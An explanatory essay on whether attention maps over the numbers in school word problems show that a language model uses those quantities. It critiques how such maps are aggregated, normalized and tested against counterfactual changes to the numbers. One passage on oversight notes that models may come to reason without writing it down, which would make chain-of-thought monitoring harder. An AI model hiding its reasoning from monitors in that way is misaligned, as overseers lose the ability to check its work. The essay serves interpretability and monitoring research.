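# Do attention maps over numbers show that a language model uses the quantities in a word problem?

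## The claim and the background needed to test it

Large language models are neural networks that continue a text. Given a school word problem, a model can write out a solution sentence by sentence. As it writes, it computes attention weights, which determine how much each point in the text draws on each earlier point. Researchers can record these weights and add up the attention from each sentence of the solution to each number. The result is a stepwise attention map, a table with sentences as rows and numbers as columns, usually drawn as a grid of brighter and fainter cells. Some researchers take a bright column as a sign that the model used that number and a faint one as a sign that the model overlooked it.

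One problem serves as the example throughout. Dave wins 14 tickets at an arcade, loses 2 and spends 10 on toys. How many does he have left? The answer is 2. *Improving Reasoning Capabilities in Small Models through Mixture-of-Layers Distillation* (Chen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) prints several models' solutions to this problem. Llama3-8B is an open model with about 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Its solution computes 14 − 2 = 12, states that Dave used 10 tickets, and finishes with 12 − 10 = 2. The researchers trained GPT-2 Medium, which is more than twenty times smaller, on solutions written by the larger model. One version of it states all three facts, including that Dave used 10 tickets to buy toys, but computes 14 − 2 = 12 and stops without subtracting the 10. A dropped condition is a given fact that the solution needs but leaves out of its calculation.

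The example's answer, 2, is also the number of tickets Dave lost, so a model that copied the 2 from the question would appear to have calculated it.

### How a model writes a solution

A model handles text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, digits or groups of digits. A number may take up one token or several, depending on the model's vocabulary, and "number token" here covers both cases. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The program running the model picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, describes this procedure in detail.

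A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. A step is one segment of the problem or of that reasoning, usually a sentence. Because everything the model writes becomes part of its input, a chain of thought also serves as working memory. Once Llama3-8B has written "12", later steps can use the 12 without going back to the 14 and the 2.

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin). The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that each layer changes the hidden state in two stages. An attention block gathers information from other positions and adds the result to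 the hidden state. A feedforward network then transforms the hidden state at each position separately and adds its own result. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state at the last position into a score for every possible next token, and the scores become probabilities.

In "12 − 10 = 2", the model predicts the final 2 from the hidden state at the equals sign. It then computes the attention weights at the position of the 2 when it processes that token to predict the next one. A row of the attention map that covers the whole sentence mixes the weights from these two steps.

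### What attention computes

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, as a system for machine translation. Its attention blocks consist of attention heads, parallel units that each compute their own attention weights. For a single head, write $x_i$ for the hidden state at position $i$ as it enters the layer. The head multiplies it by three matrices, which the model learns in training and which stay fixed afterwards:

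$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

These are the query, the key and the value vector. The head then computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is a score for how well the key at an earlier position $j$ matches the query at the current position $i$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in each query and key vector, keeps the scores from becoming too large. If the components of the two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would make the gradients too small for training. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their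 sum, which gives attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Both sums include only positions up to $i$, because the model cannot use later ones.

Suppose a head at the equals sign of "12 − 10 =" could attend to only three positions, with invented scores of 2 for the 10, 1 for the 12 and 0 for the 14 in the question. The softmax would turn these scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A higher score for the 10 would lower the other two weights even if the scores for the 12 and the 14 stayed the same, so a faint entry in a map may mean only that another position scored higher. The softmax also never gives a weight of exactly zero to a position the head is allowed to attend to. Every model, including the GPT-2 Medium that dropped the 10, therefore attends to every earlier number in the literal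 sense, and any reading of a map has to rest on the size of the weights.

The original transformer had eight heads in each layer, each with queries, keys and values of length 64. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head has to average over the different kinds of information that separate heads could pick up. Another learned matrix, $W_O$, converts the heads' outputs back to the length of the hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites this arithmetic in an equivalent form, where each head works independently and adds its own contribution to the hidden state.

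In that form, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head draws on, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes from them and how it writes the result at the current position. An attention map shows only the weights produced by $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and leaves out the value vectors, which contain the information the head takes. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens. By the middle of the stack, the hidden state at Dave's 10 may contain information about tickets or the earlier loss, but not about toys, which come later in the sentence. The hidden states at "toys" and at the question mark may also contain the 10.

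### The claim in two forms

Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer, remarked in passing that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed examples of heads that seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. Textbooks explain attention with similar pictures. Jurafsky and Martin use a sentence about a chicken that did not cross the road because "it" was too tired. The position of "it" gives high weight to both "chicken" and "road", the two things the pronoun could stand for. Such pictures make intuitive sense, which makes it easy to treat attention weight as a measure of importance. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) observe in *Contribution Weights* that researchers often do this implicitly.

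The strong form of the claim is that the map shows the model using every quantity it was given. Roughly, a model uses a quantity if its answer depends on that quantity as the problem requires. For example, if Dave had spent 9 tickets, the answer should have been 3. Chen and colleagues come close to the strong form. Next to a map from the 13th layer of Llama3-8B, they print the model's correct solution to another problem, with a caption stating that the model "effectively utilizes all numerical information". Elsewhere they write that the changing pattern of attention implicitly encodes how the model captures and utilizes key information. The written solution can support the caption along with the map, whereas the strong form relies on the map alone.

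The claim is also used in reverse, as a diagnosis that a faint column shows the model dropped a condition. Chen and colleagues compare the attention maps of small models that lost a number with the map of Llama3-8B. Their own model's map resembles Llama3-8B's more closely, and they take this as a sign that their model grasps the numerical conditions more fully.

Similar inferences appear in work that isn't about numbers. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) examines whether models benefit from worked examples placed before a question, and treats low attention weights on those examples as a sign that the model "largely ignores" them. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) tracks the average position in the chain of thought that each final-answer token attends to, and describes the drift of that average as a reading strategy.

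### The argument in four premises

Neither form of the claim follows from the attention formula alone. Spelled out, the reasoning needs these premises:

1. The aggregated map shows where each step attends.
2. Attention to a number's position carries that number's value into the step.
3. A quantity that receives little attention was not used.
4. A value carried into a step enters the step's calculation.

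The strong form needs premises 1, 2 and 4, while the diagnostic form needs only 1 and 3. One form could therefore be true while the other is false, and evidence against conclusions drawn from bright columns does not automatically count against conclusions drawn from faint ones.

The map in Premise 1 is made of weights that the model really computed, but aggregating them can hide the ones that matter. A sentence contains many token positions, and a model has many heads in many layers, so each cell of the map combines a large number of separate weights. Suppose a model has 32 layers of 32 heads, and a single head attends to the 10 with a weight of 0.9. In an average over all 1,024 heads, that weight contributes less than 0.001, so the average would be correct but wouldn't reveal the one event that mattered.

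Premise 2 has some support, because a number's position is the obvious place to find its quantity, and the head's output includes the value vector from that position, scaled by the attention weight. But the information in this vector depends on $W_V$. A head might take from the 10 only that it is a number, or that it counts tickets, which would help the model write a grammatical sentence but not subtract. The attention weight could be identical if the head took the quantity instead.

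Premise 3 has the best argument behind it. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another, so if the 10 in the question influences what the model writes at the equals sign, some head must have attended to the 10. But the information need not travel directly. Llama3-8B's last step, 12 − 10 = 2, depends on the 14, yet the model can write this step without attending to the 14 because the 12 already contains the relevant information. The 10 appears in the question, in the sentence about the toys and in the final subtraction. The subtraction could draw on the second occurrence, leaving the first one faint on the map. A value can also move into the hidden state at a neighbouring word or punctuation mark within the question. Later steps can collect it from there, but a map with columns only for numbers would not show this.

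The smaller model's failure on Dave's problem is already a counterexample of sorts to premise 4. The model wrote that Dave used 10 tickets, so the value had reached that sentence by some route, but it left the 10 out of its calculation. A map could be bright at the 10 for that sentence despite the omission. A model can also have a good reason to read a number and not calculate with it. Another problem that Chen and colleagues print mentions 6 red, 90 yellow and 16 green peaches and asks only about the red and green ones. A model that leaves out the 90 for the right reason has presumably taken in that the 90 refers to yellow peaches. A defender of premise 4 could reasonably restrict it to steps that contain a calculation, but someone would then have to read the text to find those steps, so the map alone would not be enough.

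### Why the answer matters

For someone debugging a model, the four premises correspond to different faults. If GPT-2 Medium answers 12 because it never took in the 10, the fix is to change how it processes the question. If it took in the 10 but failed to subtract, the fault is in how it plans or calculates, and that fix won't help. Trusting a faint column in the attention map too readily can lead someone to fix the wrong part of the process.

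Whether an attention map shows the use of quantities matters more when a model is trained to match it. Chen and colleagues add a term to the small model's training objective that penalises differences between its map and the larger model's. This makes sense if the map records the use of quantities. Otherwise, the small model may learn to reproduce the larger model's pattern without handling the numbers any better. Higher accuracy after such training would not show which had happened, since an extra training signal can help for other reasons.

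The question also matters to people who oversee AI systems. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as how far one can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, and lists mistakes among the things monitoring should catch. Overseers can examine a system's behavior, its written chain of thought, or its internal activations, meaning the vectors and weights it computes. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists all three among the things oversight depends on. So far monitoring has relied on the chain of thought, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expects that to become harder as models grow more capable, partly because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, overseers will have to rely more on methods that examine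 internal activations. Attention maps are among the easiest of these to use because they need little extra computation; the model already computes the weights. But a misleading map would be worse than none if an overseer took high attention to the numbers as proof that the system had considered every relevant figure in, say, a dosage or load calculation.

Most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the method needs the attention weights. Chen and colleagues note that a closed commercial model could supply written solutions for training while an open one supplied the attention weights. Outsiders cannot draw attention maps for the strongest models of 2026, and applying results from a GPT-2 or an 8-billion-parameter Llama to those models requires further argument.

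## How attention over numbers is turned into a map

Premise 1 is that the aggregated map shows where each step attends. Whether this is true depends on how the attention is aggregated. Chen and colleagues developed their aggregation method for MoLSAKI, which trains a small model on a larger model's solutions and attention patterns.

They start with the question followed by the solution and cut the text into steps at the periods. The question counts as one step even when it contains periods of its own, as Dave's does. A pattern-matching search then finds the numbers, and the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) supplies their positions. If a number takes up several tokens, those tokens count as one item. Finally, Chen and colleagues add up the attention that all the tokens in a step give to each number:

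$$A_\ell[s,n] = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{step } s} \;\; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{number } n} \bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}_{ij}$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ in layer $\ell$, averaged over the layer's heads. Each layer has its own map $A_\ell$, with a row for every step and a column for every number.

The step "He used 10 tickets to buy some toys." has nine tokens if each word and the period count as one. If the 10 in the question gets a weight of 0.05 from "used" (the position from which the model predicts the step's own 10), 0.02 from that 10, and 0.01 from each of the other seven tokens, the cell is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.07 = 0.14. The table below shows five of the twelve columns for Llama3-8B's solution. All the weights are invented.

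| Step | 14 (question) | 2 (question) | 10 (question) | 12 (step 3) | 10 (step 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The question | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Dave won 14 tickets and lost 2 tickets. | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. So, he had 14 − 2 = 12 tickets left. | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 4. He used 10 tickets to buy some toys. | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 5. So, he had 12 − 10 = 2 tickets left. | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

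The zeros mark numbers that come later in the text than the step, which the model cannot attend to. They matter for one of Chen and colleagues' main observations, that attention moves from number to number as the reasoning proceeds. Columns on the right of the map stay at zero until the solution reaches their numbers, so bright cells would drift to the right to some extent even if the model did not attend more to the numbers each step needs.

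### Which numbers get a column

Of the twelve columns in the full map, only three belong to numbers in the question, and the other nine belong to numbers that Llama3-8B wrote. The number 10 has three columns, one for the question, one for step 4 and one for the subtraction in step 5. A map that is bright overall may therefore show a model attending mostly to its own recent text, but the claim is about the quantities it was given.

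The solution determines the columns, so different solutions produce maps of different shapes. The GPT-2 Medium that did not subtract the 10 wrote three sentences, and its map has four rows and nine columns. The version trained with MoLSAKI wrote nearly the same sentences as Llama3-8B, in the same order, so both maps have five rows and twelve columns. Two models that write the same text will have somewhat similar maps for that reason alone, so the resemblance that Chen and colleagues point to comes partly from the wording. This problem does not arise during training, because both models process the larger model's solution.

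A quantity can also lack a column. In another example from Chen and colleagues, Sarah has 9 books, and Joseph had twice as many but lost 2. The printed map for Llama3-8B's solution has ten columns, and the question and solution contain exactly ten numbers in digits, so "twice", which appears once in each, evidently has no column. Chen and colleagues write that they search for "numerical words", which could include "twice". The doubling appears only as the 2 in the model's "9 * 2", which looks the same as the 2 for the lost books. If a model ignored "twice", no column would turn faint. "Half" and "a dozen" would presumably be missing from the map in the same way.

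### Sums, averages and shares

Adding up the weights favours long steps. If each of 8 tokens in a step gives a number a weight of 0.02, the cell's value is 0.16. If each of 20 tokens gives it 0.01, the value is 0.20, so the longer step scores higher although its weight per token is half as large. Adding also favours long numbers, because a number that takes up four tokens receives attention at four positions. Chen and colleagues merge tokens in this way to compare models with different tokenizers.

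An alternative is to average the attention. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) mapped attention between the sentences of long mathematical solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model, filling each cell with the mean over all pairs of tokens in the two sentences. To measure how much attention a sentence receives, they counted only attention from sentences at least four sentences later, which excludes attention to nearby text. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), which examines questions that require information from several documents, similarly divides the attention to each passage by the passage's length.

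Averaging over a step's tokens removes the advantage that longer steps have in a sum, but it dilutes strong links from single tokens. In the invented example, "used" gave the 10 a weight of 0.05, while the mean over the step's nine tokens is about 0.016. Either measure may be useful, depending on whether the question is about the attention from the whole step or from an average token, but a step can rank high on one and low on the other.

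The next choice has a larger effect. To compare the small model's map with the large model's in training, Chen and colleagues put each row through a softmax, the function that already produced the attention weights from the scores. The softmax turns differences into ratios. That suits raw scores, which can be several units apart, but attention weights and their sums are often small numbers close together. Suppose one number receives an average weight of 0.020 and another receives 0.005. The first gets four times as much, yet a softmax over the two returns 50.4% and 49.6%. Dividing each by their total would return 80% and 20%. The same happens to step 4 of the invented table:

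| Step 4 | 14 (question) | 2 (question) | 10 (question) | 12 (step 3) | 10 (step 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Share by division | 5% | 5% | 37% | 8% | 45% |
| Share by softmax | 19% | 19% | 21% | 19% | 22% |

If a step attends mainly to the 10, normalizing its attention weights by division keeps that visible, but after a softmax the step seems to attend to everything about equally. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* uses division when it computes the average position that each answer token attends to.

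A softmax also turns zeros into positive shares, because $e^0$ is 1. In the first row of the invented table, the 12 that the model has not yet written would receive about 17%. The printed map of Dave's problem seems to have been made this way. Its colour scale runs from roughly 0.075 to 0.125, which excludes the zeros that plain sums would contain but includes 0.083, the value every cell would have in an even split among twelve columns. If the map did go through a softmax, the order within each row is still correct, because a softmax preserves it. But the map doesn't show whether the brightest number received twice as much attention as the faintest or twenty times as much.

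The two choices also interact. Suppose each token in a step gives 0.02 of its attention to one number and 0.01 to another. In a step of 8 tokens, the sums are 0.16 and 0.08, and the softmax returns 52% and 48%. In a step of 40 tokens, it returns 60% and 40%. The longer step looks more selective, although the attention per token is the same.

### The measurement on 200 problems

Chen and colleagues also measured whether models attend to numbers more than to other tokens. They drew 100 problems at random from each of two collections of school word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP, and prompted three models with "Let's think step by step". The models were Llama3-8B and two students, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million), which they had trained to write solutions to such problems. They averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads and left out the first token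 of the text. Then they applied a softmax to the average for number tokens and the average for all other tokens, which gives two shares that add up to 100%. The shares for number tokens were:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 79% | 86% | 77% | 79% | 52% | 74% |
| GPT-2 Large | 80% | 76% | 68% | 50% | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 84% | 88% | 84% | 68% | 56% | 76% |

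Numbers receive the larger share of attention at every step in all three models, except in GPT-2 Large, where they tie in step 4 and fall slightly behind in step 5. Their share is lowest in step 5 in all three models, and a solution often reaches its final calculation at that step. The smallest model has the highest average share, so a high share is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic.

The percentages don't match the procedure that Chen and colleagues describe. Averages of attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so two of them can differ by at most 1, and a softmax over them cannot return more than $e/(e+1)$, or 73.1%. Nine of the fifteen values for individual steps are higher. Realistic averages would be far below 1 and would give shares very close to 50%. A softmax returns 79% only if its two inputs differ by about 1.3, which might happen if they were sums over a step's tokens. Dividing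 the average for number tokens by the sum of the two averages would also give 79% if an average number token received nearly four times as much attention as an average other token. These possibilities imply very different sizes of effect, and Chen and colleagues do not report which is right. If they compared averages per token, a share above 50% still means that numbers received more attention, whether the last operation was a softmax or a division.

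The result also depends on which tokens the numbers are compared with. The other tokens include content words like "tickets" and "lost", but also many small words like "the" and "of", which presumably lower the average. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 commonsense questions with Qwen2.5-32B, a larger open model, using keywords that the model had listed as important. The keywords received the larger share of attention in seven of ten steps. Perhaps content words in general receive more attention than filler, and numbers are one case of this. Comparing numbers with the nouns next to them would be more informative.

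Leaving out the first token matters even more. In many language models the first token is an attention sink, a position that receives much of the attention but contributes little content. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports that the first token received the most attention at every layer in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In a hypothetical text of 50 tokens, the first token might receive 0.80 of the attention, eight number tokens 0.01 each, and the other 41 tokens the remaining 0.12. Without the first token, the average is 0.010 for numbers and 0.003 for the others. Counting the first token among the others raises their average to 0.022, above the average for numbers. Chen and colleagues sensibly left it out because they wanted to know how models distribute attention within the reasoning, but the claim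 that numbers receive more attention than other tokens is true only with that exclusion.

### One layer or all of them

The 200-problem measurement averages over every layer, whereas the map of Dave's problem comes only from layer 13 of Llama3-8B. Chen and colleagues print a separate map for each of the model's 32 layers for a problem about a mailman who delivers 4 pieces of junk mail to each house in 16 blocks of 17 houses. These maps differ clearly from layer to layer, so an average over all of them could look unlike any single one. Each map also averages over the heads within its layer, which can hide patterns that appear in only some heads. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports that in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average over heads showed mostly attention to nearby text, while selected heads linked a mistake to the earlier sentence behind it.

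To find the layers where attention to numbers varies most, Chen and colleagues again took 100 problems from each collection and computed a score for every layer of Llama3-8B. With $S$ steps and $N$ numbers, the score is

$$G(A_\ell) = \frac{1}{S(N-1)} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \big| A_\ell[s,n+1] - A_\ell[s,n] \big|$$

The highest scores were in layers 13 to 15. Chen and colleagues interpret these as the layers where attention changes most from step to step, but the formula takes the difference in attention between neighbouring numbers within the same step and never compares steps. If a map has two rows, one for each step, and both are 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, the score is 0.2, although nothing changes between the steps. If the rows are instead 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, the score is 0, although the attention to every number triples.

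The peak in layers 13 to 15 therefore means that a step's attention to neighbouring numbers is most uneven there. This is still useful to know, because a layer that picks out particular numbers would score high. A layer where the first token takes less of the attention would also score high, because all the weights on numbers could then be larger, along with the differences between them.

MoLSAKI uses these scores to decide how much each layer of Llama3-8B counts in training. Layer 13 gets 60% of the weight and layers 14 and 15 get 19% each, so the training target is close to a map of three of the 32 layers. The choice of layers may matter less than these weights imply, since training on the last layers alone gave slightly higher average accuracy than any single pairing with layers 13 to 15. For the comparison on Dave's problem, Chen and colleagues set layer 13 of Llama3-8B beside layer 8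 of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, so a difference between the two maps could come from the models or from the choice of layers.

Other researchers also leave out some layers. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* uses only the middle-to-late layers. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* leaves out layer 0, on the grounds that the tokens' initial vectors dominate attention there. It also rescales the documents' shares of attention within each layer before comparing two conditions. Otherwise, a layer that gives the documents more attention overall would show larger changes for that reason alone.

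### What the first token does to comparisons between rows

Reading a map usually means comparing rows, for instance to see whether step 5 attends to different numbers than step 3. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, show that such comparisons can come out either way depending on the first token. They treat each row of attention weights as a composition, a set of parts with a fixed total. Their example has three rows:

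| Row | Token a | Token b | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| q | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| r | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

Rows p and q both give token a four times as much attention as token b, while r does the reverse. Cosine similarity is a common measure that equals 1 for rows with the same proportions. It is higher between p and r (0.996) than between p and q (0.969), because p and r give the same large share to the first token. Dropping the first token and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 makes p and q identical, at 0.80 and 0.20, and lowers the similarity between p and r to 0.471. If tokens a and b were Dave's 14 and 10 and the rows were steps, p would favour the 14 and r the 10, yet their full rows would look almost the same.

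Papamichalis and Ruane do not consider either comparison wrong. With the first token included, the measure reflects how a row divides all its attention, and without it, how the row divides the remainder. They propose a distance that separates the two. It compares the logarithms of the ratios between parts, and its square splits exactly:

$$d(p,q)^2 = d_{\text{rest}}(p,q)^2 + \big(b(p) - b(q)\big)^2$$

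The term $d_{\text{rest}}$ is the same distance computed after dropping the first token, and $b$ measures the first token's weight relative to the others. For p and q, the squared distance is 1.21 and comes entirely from the first token. For p and r, it is 3.84 and comes entirely from how the rows divide attention among the other tokens.

They then tested how often including the first token changes the result in ten pretrained models. For 50,000 sets of three attention heads per model, they checked which of two heads was more similar to a third, with and without the first token. The answer changed in about 31% to 47% of cases in the nine language models, depending on the model and the similarity measure, and in as few as 17% in the one image model. Within the first 64 tokens of a text, the first token received 68% of the attention in the smallest GPT-2 and 84% to 86% in two small Llama 3.2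 models. The same arithmetic can reverse comparisons between steps in a single solution, but the rate could be higher or lower because these tests compared heads averaged over many texts.

Judgments about whether a row is focused or diffuse have a similar weakness. Researchers often measure this with entropy, which is low when most of the weight falls on few positions, so a row may look focused only because most of its weight is on the first token. For example, a row of 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025 has an entropy of 0.23, while a row of 0.5, 0.4995 and 0.0005 has an entropy of 0.70. If the first token is excluded, the first row's remaining weight is split evenly between the other two positions, while nearly all of the second row's is on one.

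Chen and colleagues' map has no column for the first token, but the problem remains because of the softmax. A softmax turns row p's weights on tokens a and b, 0.08 and 0.02, into 51.5% and 48.5%. It turns row q's weights, 0.24 and 0.06, into 54.5% and 45.5%. The ratio is four to one in both rows, but row p, which gives more weight to the first token, looks flatter. Dividing each weight by the sum of the two would give 80% and 20% in both rows.

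Rows also differ in which positions they can attend to. Papamichalis and Ruane compare rows only over positions available to all of them. In Dave's map, the only numbers available throughout steps 2 to 5 are the three in the question. When we keep only those columns and divide each row's weights by their sum, step 3 of the invented table gives 48% to the 14, 43% to the 2 and 10% to the 10, while step 5 gives 22%, 22% and 56%. Step 5's original weights on these three numbers add up to only 0.09, compared with 0.28 for the 12 and the 10 from earlier steps of the solution. The rescaled row should be shown with that 0.09 total, because on its own it makes step 5 appear to concentrate on the 10 in the question.

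## What counts as using a quantity and how to test for it

"The model used the 10" can mean at least six things, which the table lists roughly from least to most demanding. Each of the first five rows gives an example of a model that meets that definition but none of the later ones.

| What the model does with the number | Example |
|---|---|
| Attends to it | A head at the equals sign gives the 10 a high weight but takes from it only that it is a number. |
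| Holds its value in a recoverable form | Llama3-8B adds the red and green peaches without mentioning the 90 yellow ones, although its hidden states may well contain the 90. |
| Writes it down | GPT-2 Medium writes that Dave used 10 tickets and never subtracts them. |
| Puts it into an operation | A model that has memorised the answer writes "12 − 10 = 2", but would still finish with 2 if Dave had spent 7. |
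| Depends on it for the answer | A model adds the 10 instead of subtracting it and answers 22. |
| Gives it the right role | A model computes 14 − 2 − 10 = 2 and would answer 5 if Dave had spent 7. |

Chen and colleagues give an example in which a small model trained with their own method puts numbers in the wrong roles. A baseball coach buys 9 baseballs at $3 each, and a basketball coach buys 8 basketballs at $14 each. How much more did the basketball coach spend? The correct answer is 112 − 27 = 85. The model writes that the baseball coach spent (9 × 3) − (8 × 14), turns this into 63, and ends with 19. All four numbers appear in the calculation, so checking only for their presence would miss the error.

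### Defining use by changing the number

The claim about attention maps concerns the last two rows of the table, since using a quantity means that the answer depends on it as the problem requires. The direct way to find out whether it does is to change the quantity and compare the new answer with the one the problem's equation gives. For Dave's problem the equation is

$$f(\text{won}, \text{lost}, \text{spent}) = \text{won} - \text{lost} - \text{spent}$$

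so $f(14, 2, 10) = 2$ and $f(14, 2, 7) = 5$. When the 10 becomes 7, a model that uses it moves from 2 to 5, and a model that drops it stays at 12. The next table adds some other ways of handling the problem, along with a change to the number of tickets lost.

| Model | Original (correct: 2) | 10 becomes 7 (correct: 5) | 2 becomes 3 (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses every quantity | 2 | 5 | 1 |
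| Drops the 10 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Drops the 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Adds the 10 | 22 | 19 | 21 |
| Copies the 2 from the question | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Recites a memorised answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Three of these models answer the original problem correctly, so only their answers to the changed versions distinguish them. The model that drops the 2 is always wrong, but it uses the 10, because its answer rises by 3, as it should, when the 10 becomes 7. Comparing changes this way works for problems that involve only addition and subtraction. With multiplication, an error elsewhere in the calculation also alters the size of the change. A single substitution proves little because a model could guess 5, so a careful test uses several values and measures how often the answer changes as it should.

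Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, gave this kind of test a formal basis. They changed the numbers in a problem in two ways. In one, the correct answer was free to change, and a good model should respond. They call this response sensitivity. In the other, they held the correct answer fixed, as when both numbers in a subtraction rise by the same amount. A model whose answer changes in this case is reacting to the particular numbers rather than the result they give, which they call brittleness. Among thirteen GPT models, the larger ones without instruction training tended to be more sensitive but not necessarily less brittle, while the GPT-3 Davinci models improved greatly on both.

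Their simplest measure counts any change in the model's prediction, so a model that adds the 10 and moves from 22 to 19 would pass as sensitive. A second measure looks at the probabilities of the two correct answers. If $g$ is the old answer and $g'$ the new one, and $P$ and $P'$ are the model's probabilities before and after the change, it equals

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P(g) - P'(g)}{P'(g)} + \frac{P'(g') - P(g')}{P(g')}\right)$$

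Suppose changing the 10 to 7 lowers the probability of "2" from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises that of "5" from 0.1 to 0.5. The two fractions are 5 and 4, and the measure is 4.5. We would not expect a model that adds the 10 to shift probability from "2" to "5".

### Why every copy of the number has to change

A test that changes a quantity has to change every copy of it and every number calculated from it. Suppose a researcher changes the 10 in the question to 7, keeps the 10 in Llama3-8B's sentence about the tickets for toys, and lets the model write the last step. The model can take the 10 from its own sentence and answer 2. It would then seem not to use the quantity, although it used the other copy. Editing only the sentence about the toys has the same problem, because the model can take the 10 from the question. If both say 7, a model that uses the quantity should answer 5 whichever copy it reads.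 The 12 in the written solution is calculated from the 14 tickets Dave wins, so if he wins 16 instead, the 12 must become 14.

Changing the question and letting the model write a new solution avoids the editing and is the better test for most purposes. But if the new solution is worded differently, its attention map is hard to compare with the old one.

When a number appears in both the question and the written solution, changing one copy can show which one the model uses. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines two extremes: stepwise reasoning, where each new step depends only on the previous written step, and skip-step reasoning, where it depends only on the original question. If the question has Dave spending 10 tickets and the written solution has him spending 7, a stepwise model answers 5 and a skip-step model answers 2. On an unedited problem,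 both would write the same correct solution, so reading it would not distinguish them.

An informal experiment from 2023 tried this on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It started with solutions to GSM8K problems that had led to the right answer, replaced one randomly chosen number in each with another at most 3 away, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. GPT-4 still reached the right answer in 68% of cases, and the older GPT-3.5 in 33%. GPT-4's figure was still 65% on problems that it could solve only with a chain of thought, which suggests that its success did not come only from problems where it could do without the written reasoning. It may have corrected the altered number using the question or the earlier steps, as a person does with a typo.

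Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, repeated the idea on a larger scale with open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They altered one step of a correct solution, cut the text off after it and had the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K, where the alteration changed a number or an operator, only 3.9% of the continuations followed the altered step to a wrong answer, while 94.5% reached the right answer without mentioning the change. The number of remaining continuations counted as open corrections depends on the instructions given to the grading model, but the 3.9% does not. On a set of harder, purely arithmetical problems, altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with about 12% on GSM8K and 78% on the arithmetical problems.

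Jia and Mu conclude that written steps matter more to the answer when the task is hard for the model, but they note that a model can ignore an altered step and still reason well. Gemma's answer did not change when a number in its own solution was altered, which shows only that the altered copy did not decide the answer. Gemma could still have used that quantity, because the question still contained the original number.

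### Hard cases for the definition

If a model has seen Dave's problem in training, it may recite the answer, 2, from memory. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests for this by changing one number in the question by a small amount. It leaves out years, ordinals and fractions, because changing them would often spoil the meaning. A model that relies on memory may keep the old answer. But a model could recite the answer when the number is 10 and calculate it when the number is 7. That model would pass the test and meet the definition of using the quantity, even though its answer to the original problem came from memory. The definition covers only how a model's answers vary across versions of a problem, so finding out how it produced a particular answer requires examining its internal computation.

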